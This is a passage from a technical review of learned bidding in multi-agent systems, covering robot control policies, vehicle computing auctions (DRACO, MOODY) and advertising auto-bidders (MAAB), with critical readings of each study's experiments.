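All-Pay was clearly the best at feeding cats, while Winner-Pays did no better than the best single policy. That policy learned from a reward that gave more weight to requests close to expiry. If two active cats have 1 and 4 steps left, for example, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The other three single policies lacked this weighting and scored between −52 and −14, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

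The two auctions ranked in the opposite order from what the theorems suggest, since the most urgent policy always wins under Winner-Pays and only usually wins under All-Pay. This may be because a losing bid carries no penalty under Winner-Pays. Policies trained under that rule spread their bids fairly evenly from 0 to 6, while the All-Pay policies mostly bid low, so a high bid probably carried more information under All-Pay. Shabadi and Mallik didn't test this explanation.

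It is also unclear how much of All-Pay's lead over the single policy comes from the auction. All eight cat policies share one neural network, which learns from eight separate reward signals for each stretch of experience, while the single policy learns from one reward signal. The cat policies also use attention pooling, which condenses information about any number of cats into a fixed-length summary, and the settings listed for the single policy do not include it. Without pooling, All-Pay averaged only 37.7, with a standard deviation of 50.3, so some runs must have performed very badly.

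Information about the other cats mattered less than one might expect, given that a policy's control gain depends on where the robot would otherwise go. All-Pay policies that could see only their own cat still scored 67.6. Under Winner-Pays, such policies averaged 55.8, above the 49.4 of those that saw everything, though their scores varied more between seeds.

When Shabadi and Mallik set the penalty to zero, all the policies overbid and the robot fed fewer cats in time. When they set it too high, the policies stopped competing. Performance was also poor when the policies had only one bid level. A single level should leave the choice of winner to chance, so this result suggests that the bids help in the cat-feeding task. Intermediate bidding intervals worked best, because very short ones made the robot switch back and forth between cats and long ones kept it from serving them all.

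In Assault the auction may have contributed very little, because most bids were 0 and a random draw usually decided which policy took control. Shabadi and Mallik acknowledge that the improvement over the single policy may come mainly from splitting the game into separate targets. A version that picked a target's policy at random, without bidding, would have tested this directly. In Air-Raid the policies did bid, often the maximum allowed, but the auctions' lead of roughly 350 points is small compared with the single policy's standard deviation of 1,170.

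### A policy for the battery

In a harder version of the cat-feeding task, the robot has a battery that lasts 50 moves. The cats have priorities from 1 to 4, and the robot can recharge at three stations, which also move. A ninth policy, with a separate network, bids for the chance to recharge. If the battery runs out, the robot gets a tow to the nearest station and a full charge.

Under the All-Pay auction, the robot reached a priority-weighted feeding score of 194.6, compared with 111.9 under a single policy, and ran out of power 0.07 times per episode instead of 3.8. It also served all four priority levels, with about 17 meals per episode at the lowest level and 20 at the highest, compared with about 7 and 13 under the single policy.

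This result is weaker evidence for learned bidding than it appears. Shabadi and Mallik let the charging policy bid only when the battery was close to the level needed to reach a station, and once the battery was at half or less, they added 2 to its bid without making it pay for the increase. The single policy had no such help, and its reward didn't use the urgency weighting that had worked best before. It also lost only 10 points for an empty battery, compared with 50 for an expired request, and the battery was then recharged at no further penalty, so the reward gave it little incentive to look for a charging station.

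### Fourteen cats, and one cat in the corner

Because the cat policies are copies of one network, the system can handle more cats than it trained with. Shabadi and Mallik trained it on eight cats, then added copies without further training. The worst-served cat in each episode received an average of 8.2 meals with eight cats, 5.7 with ten, 5.9 with twelve and 4.1 with fourteen. Some decline is unavoidable, since one robot has to divide the same 2,000 steps among more cats, but the auction left no cat position entirely unserved. These results come from the training checkpoint that did best in evaluation, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

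Sharing a network makes this growth easy, but it makes the policies only partly independent learners. Each copy sees which cat it is responsible for and earns its own reward, yet whatever one copy learns about bidding changes the bids of all the others. Eight separately trained policies might develop different bidding habits, or one might learn to keep the rest from winning control. The battery test comes closer to separate training because it uses two networks, but the charging policy's special rules make it hard to draw conclusions from the test.

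The auction also compares policies one at a time, so it can't add up the interests of a group. Suppose a cat in one corner has a control gain of 8, and five cats in the opposite corner have a gain of 4 each when the alternative is driving away from them. Turning towards the five is worth 20 in total, but the single cat has the highest bid and probably wins. The formula understates the problem, because each of the five expects a neighbour to steer the same way if it doesn't, and so has less reason to bid. Shabadi and Mallik suggest accounting for "group urgencies", perhaps through majority voting. If policies that proposed the same move could pool their bids, each would have a reason to let its neighbours pay, so the designer would also need a new payment rule.

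### Budgets and guarantees on a known map

The learned auction doesn't guarantee that any particular goal will succeed, but an earlier method does so for two goals on a map that the designer knows completely. In *Auction-Based Scheduling*, Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) give two policies budgets that add up to 1. At every step, the higher bidder chooses the next move and pays its bid to the other policy. The loser then has more to spend later, so neither policy can keep control forever by bidding high.

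For each place on the map, the method computes a threshold T. A policy with a budget above T can reach its goal whatever the other policy does. T is 0 at the goal itself and 1 at a dead end. Everywhere else it is the average over the best and worst next places:

T = ½ (T_best + T_worst)

The policy bids half the difference between the two thresholds. If it wins, it pays its bid and moves the robot to the best place. If it loses, it receives at least as much as it bid. In both cases, its budget stays above the threshold of the place where the robot ends up.

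For example, a robot is at a fork with rooms 1 and 2 on the left path and rooms 3 and 4 on the right. The first policy must reach room 1, 2 or 4, and the second must reach room 2 or 3. Their thresholds at the fork are ¼ and ½. These add up to less than 1, so a total budget of 1 can be split to cover both, such as into 0.4 and 0.6. The first policy bids 0.25 to go left, where either room will do. The second bids 0 because both paths are equally good for it. The first wins and pays its bid to the second, leaving budgets of 0.15 and 0.85. The second policy then bids 0.5, wins, and picks room 2, which satisfies both.

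This guarantee no longer holds if the thresholds add up to 1 or more, as they did in one of four grid problems that Avni and colleagues tried. They also offer a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the other policy sensibly pursues its own goal instead of wasting moves on sabotage. Suitable budgets for this weaker guarantee always exist when each goal is to reach some target, the goals are compatible, and every place on the map has at most two exits.

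Extending the method beyond two goals is difficult, because a policy's own budget no longer determines whether it can succeed. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) gives an example with three players and 11 coins, in which the winner of each auction splits its bid between the other two players. Player 1 has 3 coins and must win one of two auctions, while the others work together to stop it. If they hold 4 coins each, player 2 can win the first auction by bidding all 4, which leaves player 3 with 6 coins and player 1 with 5, so player 3 can win the second. If one of them holds all 8 coins instead, player 1 succeeds.

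Avni and Murra prove that, with suitable rules for ties and rounding, one side or the other can always force a win. This makes it possible to schedule three or more goals with budgets, and they work through a small example with three. But they show that finding out which side can win is PSPACE-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method to exist.

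## Vehicles that learn to bid for shared computing

Cars at a junction belong to different owners, unlike the policies that steered the cat-feeding robot, which belonged to one designer. A self-driving car needs a lot of computing to recognise objects in camera images and plan its path, and it can send some of this work to servers near the road or further away. When many cars do this at once, the servers can't finish every job in time. *Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Making Decentralized Offloading Decisions* (Tan, Khalili and colleagues, 2022) proposes that cars bid for computing time and learn both how much to bid and when to wait. In the earlier *Learning to Entangle Radio Resources in Vehicular Communications* (2018), pairs of vehicles compete for radio frequencies in sealed second-price auctions.

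### Who knows what

The vehicles are the bidders and the only participants that learn. An admission unit at the roadside is the auctioneer, and two sites, one nearby and one remote, do the computing.

Each vehicle has data on its own jobs and their deadlines, the number of bidders, how busy the computing sites are, and the prices in past auctions. It doesn't have access to other vehicles' bids or valuations. The admission unit receives every bid, along with the vehicle's estimate of how much computing it needs, but updates from the remote site arrive late.

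Tan and colleagues keep valuations private because they expect vehicle users to have their own goals, to be reluctant to share information, and to disobey a central planner. In the experiments, however, the simulator assigns the valuations, which increase linearly with the resources a job needs and never exceed the vehicle's budget. In a doctoral thesis on the whole project, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Decision-Making*, Tan (2023) explains that a price here represents a job's priority and concedes that real bidders may not know their valuations precisely.

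### One round

1. A job arrives, and the vehicle estimates how much computing it needs.
2. The vehicle either submits the job with a price or backs off, which means that it waits before bidding.
3. The admission unit ranks the bids for each type of service. If n slots are free, the n highest bidders get them and each pays the highest losing bid.
4. The unit sends the admitted jobs to the computing sites, favouring the less busy one. It tells the vehicles whether they won, the price, and how much of the capacity is in use.
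5. A vehicle that lost can bid again before the deadline, up to a fixed number of times.

A job fails if the unit turns it away for good or if a site can't finish it in time.

### Why waiting changes the best bid

When each bidder wants one of several identical slots, the highest losing bid is the VCG payment, so truthful bidding is best in a single auction. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their auction loses this property because it adds budgets and costs. For one type of service, with costs written as positive numbers, a vehicle's utility is

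u = α [z(v − p) − (1 − z)c] − (1 − α)q + W(1 − β)

Here α is 1 if the vehicle bids and 0 if it waits, and z is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The slot is worth v to the vehicle and has price p. The penalty is c for a rejected bid and q for waiting. The last term, with weight W, rewards every vehicle when the fraction β of capacity in use is low.

Suppose a slot is worth 10, a rejection costs 4 and waiting costs 1, and ignore the last term. The junction is busy, so a bid of 9 would win only 30% of the time, at an average price of 7. The vehicle expects the next round to be quieter, with a 90% chance of winning at an average price of 4. That round is worth

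0.9 × (10 − 4) − 0.1 × 4 = 5

Waiting for it is therefore worth 5 − 1 = 4. Bidding now, and again in the next round after a rejection, is worth

0.3 × (10 − 7) + 0.7 × (5 − 4) = 1.6

The vehicle should wait unless the deadline falls before the next round. In that case, waiting brings a penalty of 1 and losing the job a further penalty of 4, for a total of −5, which is worse than the −1.9 from bidding 9 now.

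A vehicle's best bid is the slot's value, v, minus the value of losing. If a quiet round is still to come, losing is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so the vehicle should bid 10 − 1 = 9. If there is no second chance, losing is worth −4, so it should bid 14 if its budget allows, even though the slot is worth only 10.

The payment rule no longer determines how a vehicle should bid. The value of losing a round depends on later prices, which depend on what the other vehicles learn. If they all wait for the same round because they expect it to be quiet, it will be busy. A large job admitted now may also still occupy a server several rounds later.

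The theorems mostly leave out this difficulty. Tan and colleagues prove that, when jobs outnumber slots, some Nash equilibrium maximises the bidders' total utility, but the proof covers only rounds in which the vehicles bid. They write it out for two bidders and one type of service, and describe the extension to more as straightforward.

When there are enough slots for everyone, the price is 0, and the 2022 formula then removes v as well. A vehicle gains by bidding at once if

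q > W × (resources the job needs) / (total capacity)

With W = 10 and a capacity of 150 units, a job that needs 3 units should wait only if waiting costs less than 0.2, while a job that needs 30 units should wait if waiting costs less than 2. The other vehicles' choices don't affect this comparison, so an equilibrium is easy to find. Vehicles use learning for the hard case, a congested junction where they can wait.

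### Learning a price and a waiting time

In DRACO, the learning method developed by Tan and colleagues, each vehicle has an actor-critic learner made up of two neural networks. The critic estimates how good the current situation is, and the actor chooses what to do. Both networks take as input a short history of the vehicle's jobs, the number of bidders, the load on the system, the final prices and the vehicle's own utility. The vehicle can't see its competitors' bids, so it uses past prices instead.

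For each type of service, the actor outputs a joint normal distribution over two numbers, a price and α, and the vehicle draws both from it. If α is above a fixed threshold, the vehicle bids. Otherwise, α determines how long it waits. The two numbers can be correlated, so a vehicle can learn to combine low prices with long waits.

After each round, the learner computes

δ = u − ū + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

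where V is the critic's estimate and ū is a running average of the vehicle's past utility. If δ is positive, the action becomes more likely. A vehicle can therefore learn to pay the cost of waiting if it usually leads to a better situation.

Another network learns to imitate the vehicle's own past behaviour, and the vehicle mixes its output with the actor's. The actor's share in round t is 1/t, so the imitating network's output soon dominates and the vehicle's behaviour changes slowly. This makes the environment more stable for the other vehicles. The technique, called fictitious self-play, is not guaranteed to converge in this game, but Tan and colleagues report much better performance with it than with the actor-critic learner alone.

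### Thirty vehicles and a junction

The vehicles in the baseline group didn't learn. Their jobs all had the same priority, so the admission unit handled them in order of arrival. Both groups used the same method for spreading jobs between the two computing sites.

The first test had 30 stationary vehicles with randomly generated jobs, and total capacity ranged from 50 to 230 units.

| Measure | Learning vehicles compared with non-learning ones |
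|---|---|
| Failure rate | 40% lower on average |
| Capacity needed for a 2% failure rate, with one repeat bid allowed | 38% lower |
| Repeat bids, with up to five allowed | 32% fewer on average |
| Use of the remote site when capacity was scarce | up to 18% higher |
| Variation in the use of the remote site | up to 21% lower |

In one training run with 60 units of capacity, for example, the failure rate ended at 14%, compared with 20% for the baseline. When the vehicles did not learn, the remote site swung between overload and idleness because the admission unit was reacting to old information, and learning smoothed these swings.

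The simulator gave each vehicle a high or a low budget at random, and those with low budgets improved the most. Vehicles that bid low learned to wait longer, especially when the deadline was far off.

For the second test, Tan and colleagues simulated a junction with a traffic light. They trained the vehicles in slow traffic, with 22 to 30 cars and plenty of capacity. The failure rate fell to 2% in training and was 4% in newly generated traffic. They then raised the speed from 10 to 30 km/h, let the number of cars vary between 14 and 30, and cut capacity from 30 to 20 units. The learning vehicles still did better than the baseline without further training.

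The street map of the junction was real, and the patterns of computing jobs came from self-driving data projects and published studies. The rest was simulated. A traffic simulator generated the cars' movements, and Tan's own program simulated the radio link, the servers and the auction.

The comparison with the baseline also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from prices and how much from timing, because non-learning vehicles could neither set priorities nor choose when to wait. Vehicles that waited for a fixed or random time would have been a useful control. Timing probably matters a good deal, since DRACO's lead shrank when vehicles could bid up to five more times and the baseline could succeed by trial and error.

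### When the reward comes at the end

In DRACO, budgets reset after every round, so a vehicle that overspends doesn't suffer for it later. Tan, Khalili and Karl (2022), in *Learning to Bid Long-Term*, let money carry over, and tested this on six abstract bidders rather than vehicles. A winner is busy for some time and can't bid again until it finishes, so a profitable win now may make it miss a better one later. A bidder receives its long-term reward only at the end of each 150-step game. In the basic version, this reward is its total profit.

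Their method, DRACO2, extends DRACO in two ways. A curiosity module predicts what will happen next and gives the bidder a bonus when the prediction is poor, which encourages it to explore. A credit-assignment module goes to work when the long-term reward arrives. It looks back over recent steps and gives each a weight ε according to how relevant it was for predicting that reward. The weights add up to 1. In each step, the bidder then learns from

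r = ξ × (prediction error) + (1 − ξ) × ε × u

where u is the immediate payoff and ξ sets the balance between curiosity and profit. If three steps paid 6, 2 and 1 and their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the weighted payoffs are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, so the step that paid least now counts most.

If backing off has a payoff of -1 but makes a large win possible, a weight can bring that payoff closer to zero but can't make it positive. The critic has to learn that waiting led to a better situation.

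Tan and colleagues first had two bidders use DRACO2, two use a version with curiosity but no credit assignment, and two use the short-term method. The DRACO2 bidders earned the most, but the others did badly, which lowered the total payoff. When all six used DRACO2 in a first-price game, only four reached the maximum payoff.

The researchers then replaced profit as the long-term reward with a standard fairness index,

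J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / [n(x₁² + … + xₙ²)]

where xᵢ is the total payment to bidder i. The index is 1 if all receive the same amount, and about 0.67 if four of six bidders share everything equally. With this reward, average profit and fairness both rose. Tan and colleagues conclude that individual gain and the common good can be maximised together. But they achieved this by changing what the bidders wanted, much as Xu and colleagues did when they trained bids on the whole group's reward. The owner of a real car could keep profit as its goal, and no experiment placed such a bidder among five fair-minded ones.

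Tan, Khalili and colleagues later tested the long-term learner at the simulated junction in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Network Resource Allocation through Auction* (2022). Tan reports that it improved on the earlier results there and was robust to different starting settings.

### Vehicles with different goals

One owner may care most about failed jobs and another about cost. In *Multi-Objective Optimization Using Adaptive Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Khalili and Karl (2024) gave each vehicle private weights for its immediate utility, its failure rate, the use of the servers and overall fairness. The weights changed at random during the simulation. A vehicle could ignore server use and fairness by giving them a weight of 0.

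Their method, MOODY, starts with shared training. Each vehicle learns for three steps with its own weights and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them into a common starting model. The vehicles are therefore not fully independent learners during this stage. Each vehicle then adapts its copy alone, retraining briefly whenever its predictions of long-term reward become less accurate than usual. This retraining took up 9–15% of the time.

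At the junction, with 14 to 30 vehicles and scarce capacity, MOODY vehicles had a failure rate 16% lower than DRACO2 vehicles and 30% lower than vehicles with only the actor-critic part. The fairness index was 0.92 for MOODY, 0.89 for DRACO2 and 0.86 for the actor-critic part alone. DRACO2 vehicles failed less often when they shared the junction with MOODY vehicles than when they were among themselves, which halved the gap in failure rate between the two.

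This comparison included only vehicles that learn, and the methods didn't have the same chance to adapt. MOODY vehicles could retrain throughout the test, DRACO2 vehicles only at the start, and the actor-critic vehicles not at all. The utilisation figures are hard to interpret, because Tan and colleagues define high utilisation as a goal but count 5–14% lower utilisation as a success.

The test also contained less conflict than its design suggests. Fairness improved as failure rates fell, and changing a vehicle's preferences barely affected either. This is a good result for the junction, but it doesn't show how well the method would work if one owner's goal could be met only at another's expense.

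Speed could be an obstacle in a real car. One bidding decision took 58 milliseconds on a small computer of the kind that might sit in a vehicle, more than half the 100-millisecond deadline for a motion-planning job in the simulation. The paper's abstract gives 6 milliseconds, but that is an estimate for a newer model of the computer.

### Drones and other networks

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives clearer support for learning in such networks than for learned waiting. In *Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, Yang, Lyu and Jamalipour (2026) simulated five companies whose drones compete to provide computing and communication at six places on the ground. Each company bids by promising computing power and bandwidth, and the company whose promise implies the shortest delay wins. The winner loses its bonus if its actual service is slower than promised. This check on the result, rather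 than a second-price payment, gives companies a reason to bid honestly.

Yang and colleagues report better service than with their baseline methods. But they treat auctions at different times as independent, because users' demands change so much, and they give companies no option to wait. At Tan's junction, the load left over from one round affects the next, which is why backing off can be worthwhile.

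Congestion also appears in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025), where an agent's penalty for using a shared server depends on how many others choose it at the same time. The paper rules out independent learners for this problem because the agents' rewards are linked. DRACO's results suggest that independent learners can still do well under congestion, though without a guarantee.

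Other projects apply learning or planning to different parts of the problem. *An Enhanced Dual-Currency VCG Auction Mechanism for Resource Allocation in IoV* (2025) uses multi-agent learning to adjust how a vehicle network divides its resources, and *Auctioning Future Services in Edge Networks with Moving Vehicles* (2025) uses contracts planned several steps ahead. A survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025), concludes that learning agents outperform fixed rules in vehicle networks. This is consistent with DRACO's lead over non-learning vehicles, but it doesn't show how much of that lead came from learning when to wait.

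## Thousands of bidding agents on an advertising platform

At the simulated junction, each vehicle's agent learned on behalf of the vehicle's owner. On an advertising platform, the company that runs the auctions often supplies the bidding agents too. An advertiser chooses a goal, such as clicks or purchases, and a budget for the day. Each time a user opens a page, the platform auctions the chance to show an ad there, called an impression, and an agent bids on the advertiser's behalf. Over T auctions, the agent tries to maximise

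v₁x₁ + … + v_T x_T, subject to p₁x₁ + … + p_T x_T ≤ B

Here v is the predicted value of an impression, x is 1 if the agent wins it and 0 otherwise, p is the price (in the simplest case the second-highest bid) and B is the budget. Unspent money has no value to the agent, so the usual argument for bidding one's true value in a second-price auction doesn't apply. Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints* that if the rivals' bids stay fixed, the agent does best by bidding each impression's value multiplied by the same factor α. With α = 0.5, it bids 2 for an impression worth 4 and 1 for an impression worth 2. It should raise α until the budget just lasts the day or α reaches its upper limit.

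### How agents bid up each other's costs

The rivals' bids can change if they use learning agents too. Suppose two agents with budgets of 6 compete for twelve identical impressions. Each has trained alone on old records in which its rival always bid 1. Any bid above 1 won at a price of 1, so bidding 2 worked as well as bidding 1.10, and both agents happened to settle on 2. Each advertiser expects to buy six impressions. When the platform switches both agents on, every impression costs 2 and each budget buys only three. The platform still collects 12, but the advertisers get half the impressions they expected.

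Something similar happened in a simulation of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, although these agents trained together. In *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2018) sorted merchants into groups by revenue and gave each group one agent. Total sales were highest with three or four groups. With more groups (they tried up to 30), the agents tended to bid high early and run out of money, which left little competition for later impressions.

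### One learner per ad

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, used a separate learning agent for each of 1,000 large ads in Alibaba's product search. Every hour, each agent set a multiplier α to one of 100 levels, and it bid α times the predicted chance of a purchase. The agents used Q-learning with a neural network, and each episode was one day, divided into 24 steps.

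The hourly steps make the agent less sensitive to differences between days. In an offline test on ten ads, an agent that learned from individual auctions got 250% more purchase value per unit of cost than the platform's ordinary keyword bidding on the day it trained on, but 10% less on another day. The hourly agent got 120% more than keyword bidding on the training day and 99% more on the other day.

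When many ads compete, each agent's reward combines its own purchase value with the total over all agents. The paper gives no weights for the two parts, as Rawat notes, and Rawat writes them as a plain sum:

rᵢ = (own purchase value) + (total purchase value of all agents)

Since the total includes the agent's own purchases, this sum counts them twice and each rival's purchases once. Leaving budgets aside, an agent would still take a sale from a rival if the sale were worth more than half as much to the agent as to the rival. The total is also a noisy signal, because one agent among a thousand has little influence on it.

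The agents trained in a simulator built from auction logs, because random bids in the live auction would have been too expensive. The logs contained complete auction records for all ads, so the simulator could change a bid and calculate the new ranking and price. The logs couldn't show whether a user would have bought something from an ad they never saw, so the simulator used predicted purchase rates. The 1,000 ads took part in about 100 million auctions a day. Training used 200 billion simulated auctions, which could run within two hours on 1,000 processors and 40 graphics chips.

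Zhao and colleagues then ran live A/B tests, which compare two methods on separate shares of traffic. The test with 1,000 ads took place on 5 February 2018. The table gives changes relative to keyword bidding.

| Ads and reward | Purchase value per unit of cost | Purchases per click | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ads with no shared keywords, own reward | +35.0% | +23.1% | −5.2% |
| 1,000 ads, own reward | +6.3% | +3.1% | −3.4% |
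| 1,000 ads, own reward plus total | +13.0% | +12.6% | −0.7% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition explains the drop from 35% to 6%. It probably explains part of it, but the ten ads were a small, selected group whose individual results ranged from −10% to +65%. The comparison between the two groups of 1,000 is more informative. Adding the total to the reward doubled the improvement, even though clicks cost slightly more than with selfish agents. Nearly all of the gain came from clicks leading to purchases more often. The shared reward therefore seems to have improved which ads reached which users, rather than stopping agents from bidding up prices.

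### From selfish to shared reward

In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022) made the balance between private and shared reward adjustable. Suppose an impression is worth 10 to advertiser 1 and 6 to advertiser 2. If each agent is rewarded only for its own advertiser's value, agent 2 gets 6 for winning and 0 for losing, so it bids as high as its budget sensibly allows. If both agents receive the total, agent 2 gets 10 when agent 1 wins and 6 when it wins itself, so it lets agent 1 win.

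Wen and colleagues simulated both extremes, selfish agents and agents with a shared reward, using two independent Q-learners. When the agents were selfish and one had 70% of the money, the richer agent won impressions worth 36 to 41 and the poorer one 16 to 21, depending on the total budget. With shared reward, impressions went mostly to whoever valued them more. At the largest total budget, selfish agents produced a combined value of 56 to 58 and platform revenue of 69 to 85. With shared reward, the combined value rose to 64, but revenue fell to between 26 and 30. The agents had learned to bid low because the combined value depends on who wins, not on the price, and low prices make the budgets last longer.

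Their system, MAAB, sits between these extremes. It divides the total reward among the agents according to their bids:

rᵢ = αᵢ × r_total, where αᵢ = exp(bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ/τ)

Here αᵢ is agent i's share of the reward, not the bidding factor from before. The temperature τ controls how much the bids affect these shares. When τ is close to 0, the highest bidder gets almost all of the reward, as with selfish agents. When τ is very large, every agent gets an equal share, so each one earns the most when the total reward is as high as possible.

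In the example, an equal split gives agent 2 a reward of 5 if advertiser 1 wins and 3 if advertiser 2 wins, so it yields. If bids can range from 0 to 5, agent 2 is sure to do at least as well by yielding when

τ ≥ (b_max − b_min) / −ln(2v₂/v₁ − 1) = 5 / 1.61 ≈ 3.1

(The theorem in the paper prints this fraction upside down, but its proof leads to the version here.) At τ = 3.1, agent 2 can get at most 5 whether it lets agent 1 win or outbids it. Matching agent 1's bid and letting it win gives agent 2 half of 10, while bidding 5 against 0 gives it five sixths of 6. If the impression were worth at least twice as much to advertiser 1 as to advertiser 2, agent 2 would let agent 1 win at almost any temperature. The formula also gives agents a direct incentive to bid high, because even a losing agent gets a larger share the closer its bid is to the winner's.

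### Protecting the platform's revenue

This wasn't enough to protect revenue, so Wen and colleagues paired every bidder with a second learner, called a bar agent, which sets a minimum bid for it. If the bid falls below this bar, neither agent gets a reward. Otherwise, the bidder gets its share of the total and the bar agent gets the auction price. The bar agent therefore gains by pushing bids up, but gets nothing if it sets the bar too high.

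The bars exist only in training. The auction rules stay the same, but the agents have learned to bid higher. An ordinary reserve price, by contrast, is an auction rule that bidders can take into account.

In an offline test, agents without bars produced a total value of 104.0 and revenue of 99.6. A fixed bar of 1 raised revenue to 114.3 without reducing total value. A fixed bar of 4 raised it to 164.9, but total value fell to 99.3. The learned bars gave a total value of 103.9 and revenue of 134.6. With them, the platform earned 35% more than it did without bars from almost the same allocation of impressions, at the advertisers' expense.

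### Three learners for millions of advertisers

A platform with millions of advertisers can't easily train a network for each, and most would win too rarely to learn much. Wen and colleagues grouped advertisers by goal: clicks, purchases, or products added to a shopping cart. Each group has one learner, which chooses an average bid for a period of, say, 15 minutes. In training, an individual advertiser bids

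(group's bid) × (its value for the impression) / (group's average value)

with the ratio capped at 3. If the group's bid is 2 and an impression is worth 1.5 times the group's average to a shoe shop, the shop bids 3. In the live system, each advertiser instead feeds its own data into the group's policy.

Grouping makes training feasible, but it removes most of the competition within each group from the model. Two shoe shops that both want clicks share a learner, and which shop wins affects that learner's reward only through the value of the impression. The system has millions of bidders but only three learners, and in the offline tests even these three shared one network.

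### Offline and live results

The offline data came from six hours of auctions in November 2020. The total value in the table is the sum of what the three groups won, each as a percentage of the most that group could have won.

| Method | Equal budgets: total value | Revenue | Unequal budgets: total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bids set by hand | 64.5 | 16.9 | 64.5 | 16.9 |
| Selfish, trained one at a time | 101.0 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 75.5 |
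| Selfish, trained together | 104.1 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Fully shared reward | 104.3 | 66.9 | 103.0 | 52.9 |
| MAAB | 105.3 | 80.6 | 103.4 | 69.0 |

Every learning method achieved most of the gain over manual bids. MAAB clearly beat selfish agents that trained together when budgets were unequal, but with equal budgets its lead was about as large as the variation between its three training runs. Selfish agents that trained together also paid more than those that trained one at a time. Ignoring rivals can raise costs, as in the example with twelve impressions, but selfish agents that adapt to each other may compete even harder.

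Wen and colleagues tested MAAB live on 1% of Taobao's traffic from 30 January to 3 February 2021. Total value was 4.6% higher than with selfish agents that trained together, and all three groups of advertisers got 4–5% more value. The platform's revenue was 3.9% lower because advertisers paid less in total. The paper gives no margins of error for these results.

### Whose agent is it?

As Rawat puts it, the bidder belongs to the platform but spends the advertiser's money. The platform also chooses the temperature and trains the bars, while the advertiser sets only a goal and a budget. In the offline test with unequal budgets, the advertisers seeking clicks had the most money. Their result fell from 35.3 with selfish agents to 31.3 with MAAB, while the other two groups gained about 4 points each. A click-seeking advertiser would have been better off with a selfish agent, but had no way to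 ask for one. In the live test, no group lost out on average, though some individual advertisers may have.

No agent represents the buyers. Jin and colleagues argue that higher sales benefit everyone, because merchants earn more, buyers find products they want, and the platform's long-term revenue grows. But none of these experiments measured buyers' satisfaction, and a reward based on purchase value favours an expensive product over a cheaper one that would suit the buyer just as well.

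Whether low bids count as a fault also depends on who runs the agents. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a third party that manages several advertisers' bids and lets only the advertiser with the highest value compete with outsiders. The participants get more value and meet their spending targets more reliably than if they bid separately. In a second-price auction, holding back the other bids can also lower the price, which a platform would call collusion.

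### Automated bidding in 2025 and 2026

Most of the industry did not follow either Alibaba system. Mou and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, report that the most common methods in industry still train each agent as if the others' bids were fixed, because this approach can handle large numbers of agents. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) lists only three studies of multi-agent reinforcement learning for bidding, from 2018, 2021 and 2022.

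Safety is another reason for training agents separately. Rawat describes a system at Meta that improves an existing bidding rule using records of past campaigns. An untested policy could lose millions of dollars within hours, and even the mild random variation needed to collect the data reduced performance by about half a percent. The new rule improved Meta's main measure by 0.17% and 0.16% in two live tests of about 50 billion impressions each.

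Recent research mostly follows the same approach. *Permutation Equivariant Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2025) trains one representative advertiser against others with fixed policies. Many tests use *AuctionNet* (2024), a public dataset with 48 bidding agents and more than 500 million auction records. In the main tests of *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026), the other 47 advertisers never change their bids, but in some further tests they respond.

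Researchers now account for competition between learners mainly when they test bidding policies. In *PlatformBid*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on logs and then had all 48 advertisers use them at once, with a floor price to stop them from jointly bidding low. Their method, BidFlow, scored highest when everyone used it. In a test with sparse feedback, half the advertisers used BidFlow and half used an older method. The BidFlow half scored 36.0 and the overall average was 26.5, which implies a score of about 17 for the other half. A test against fixed bids could not have revealed this harm to the other advertisers. In a 13-day live test on the video platform Kuaishou, BidFlow raised revenue by 0.30%, and the platform has since adopted it for its live-streaming ads.

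Some systems are called "multi-agent" because their parts cooperate as agents within one bidding system, not because the agents compete as bidders. In *HOBA* (2026), the agents are layers of the system, and a language model adjusts settings every hour for the layers below it. *AdCoEvo* (2026) jointly trains agents that have different roles in ad delivery.

Mou and colleagues returned to the original problem, with 1,000 competing agents. In their simulation, MAAB produced 3% more total value than a single-agent method, and Jin's system produced less than 1% more. In their own method, the platform calculates bidding factors for all agents together. It looks for a Nash equilibrium and, if there are several, for the one with the highest total value. In a small example with three advertisers, two equilibria differed by 5.2%. At a middle setting, the method beat the single-agent baseline by 5%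 in total value and 3% in revenue, and about 77% of runs met the equilibrium condition to within 5%. A network then learns to predict these factors, so the agents no longer learn from their own rewards.

Even central coordination can't guarantee every advertiser a good result. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) proves that no efficient method that scales bids can keep regret low for all bidders in every market while respecting their budgets, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy. Regret is the gap between what a bidder achieved and the best it could have achieved in hindsight. In the paper's simulations, common algorithms cycled with only three bidders, and everyone's regret kept growing. The proof covers the worst case, so particular markets may behave better. Earlier theory also guarantees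 that with some of these algorithms, the bidders together get at least half of the best possible total, by a measure that accounts for budgets.

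## Language-model agents that bid for messages and machine time

When language-model agents work in a team, every message uses tokens to write and more tokens for each agent that reads it. Coding agents that share one computer also have to wait for each other. In two recent systems, agents bid for permission to send a message (DALA) or for time on a shared machine (SCARCE), but only DALA trains its bidders.

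### What a message is worth

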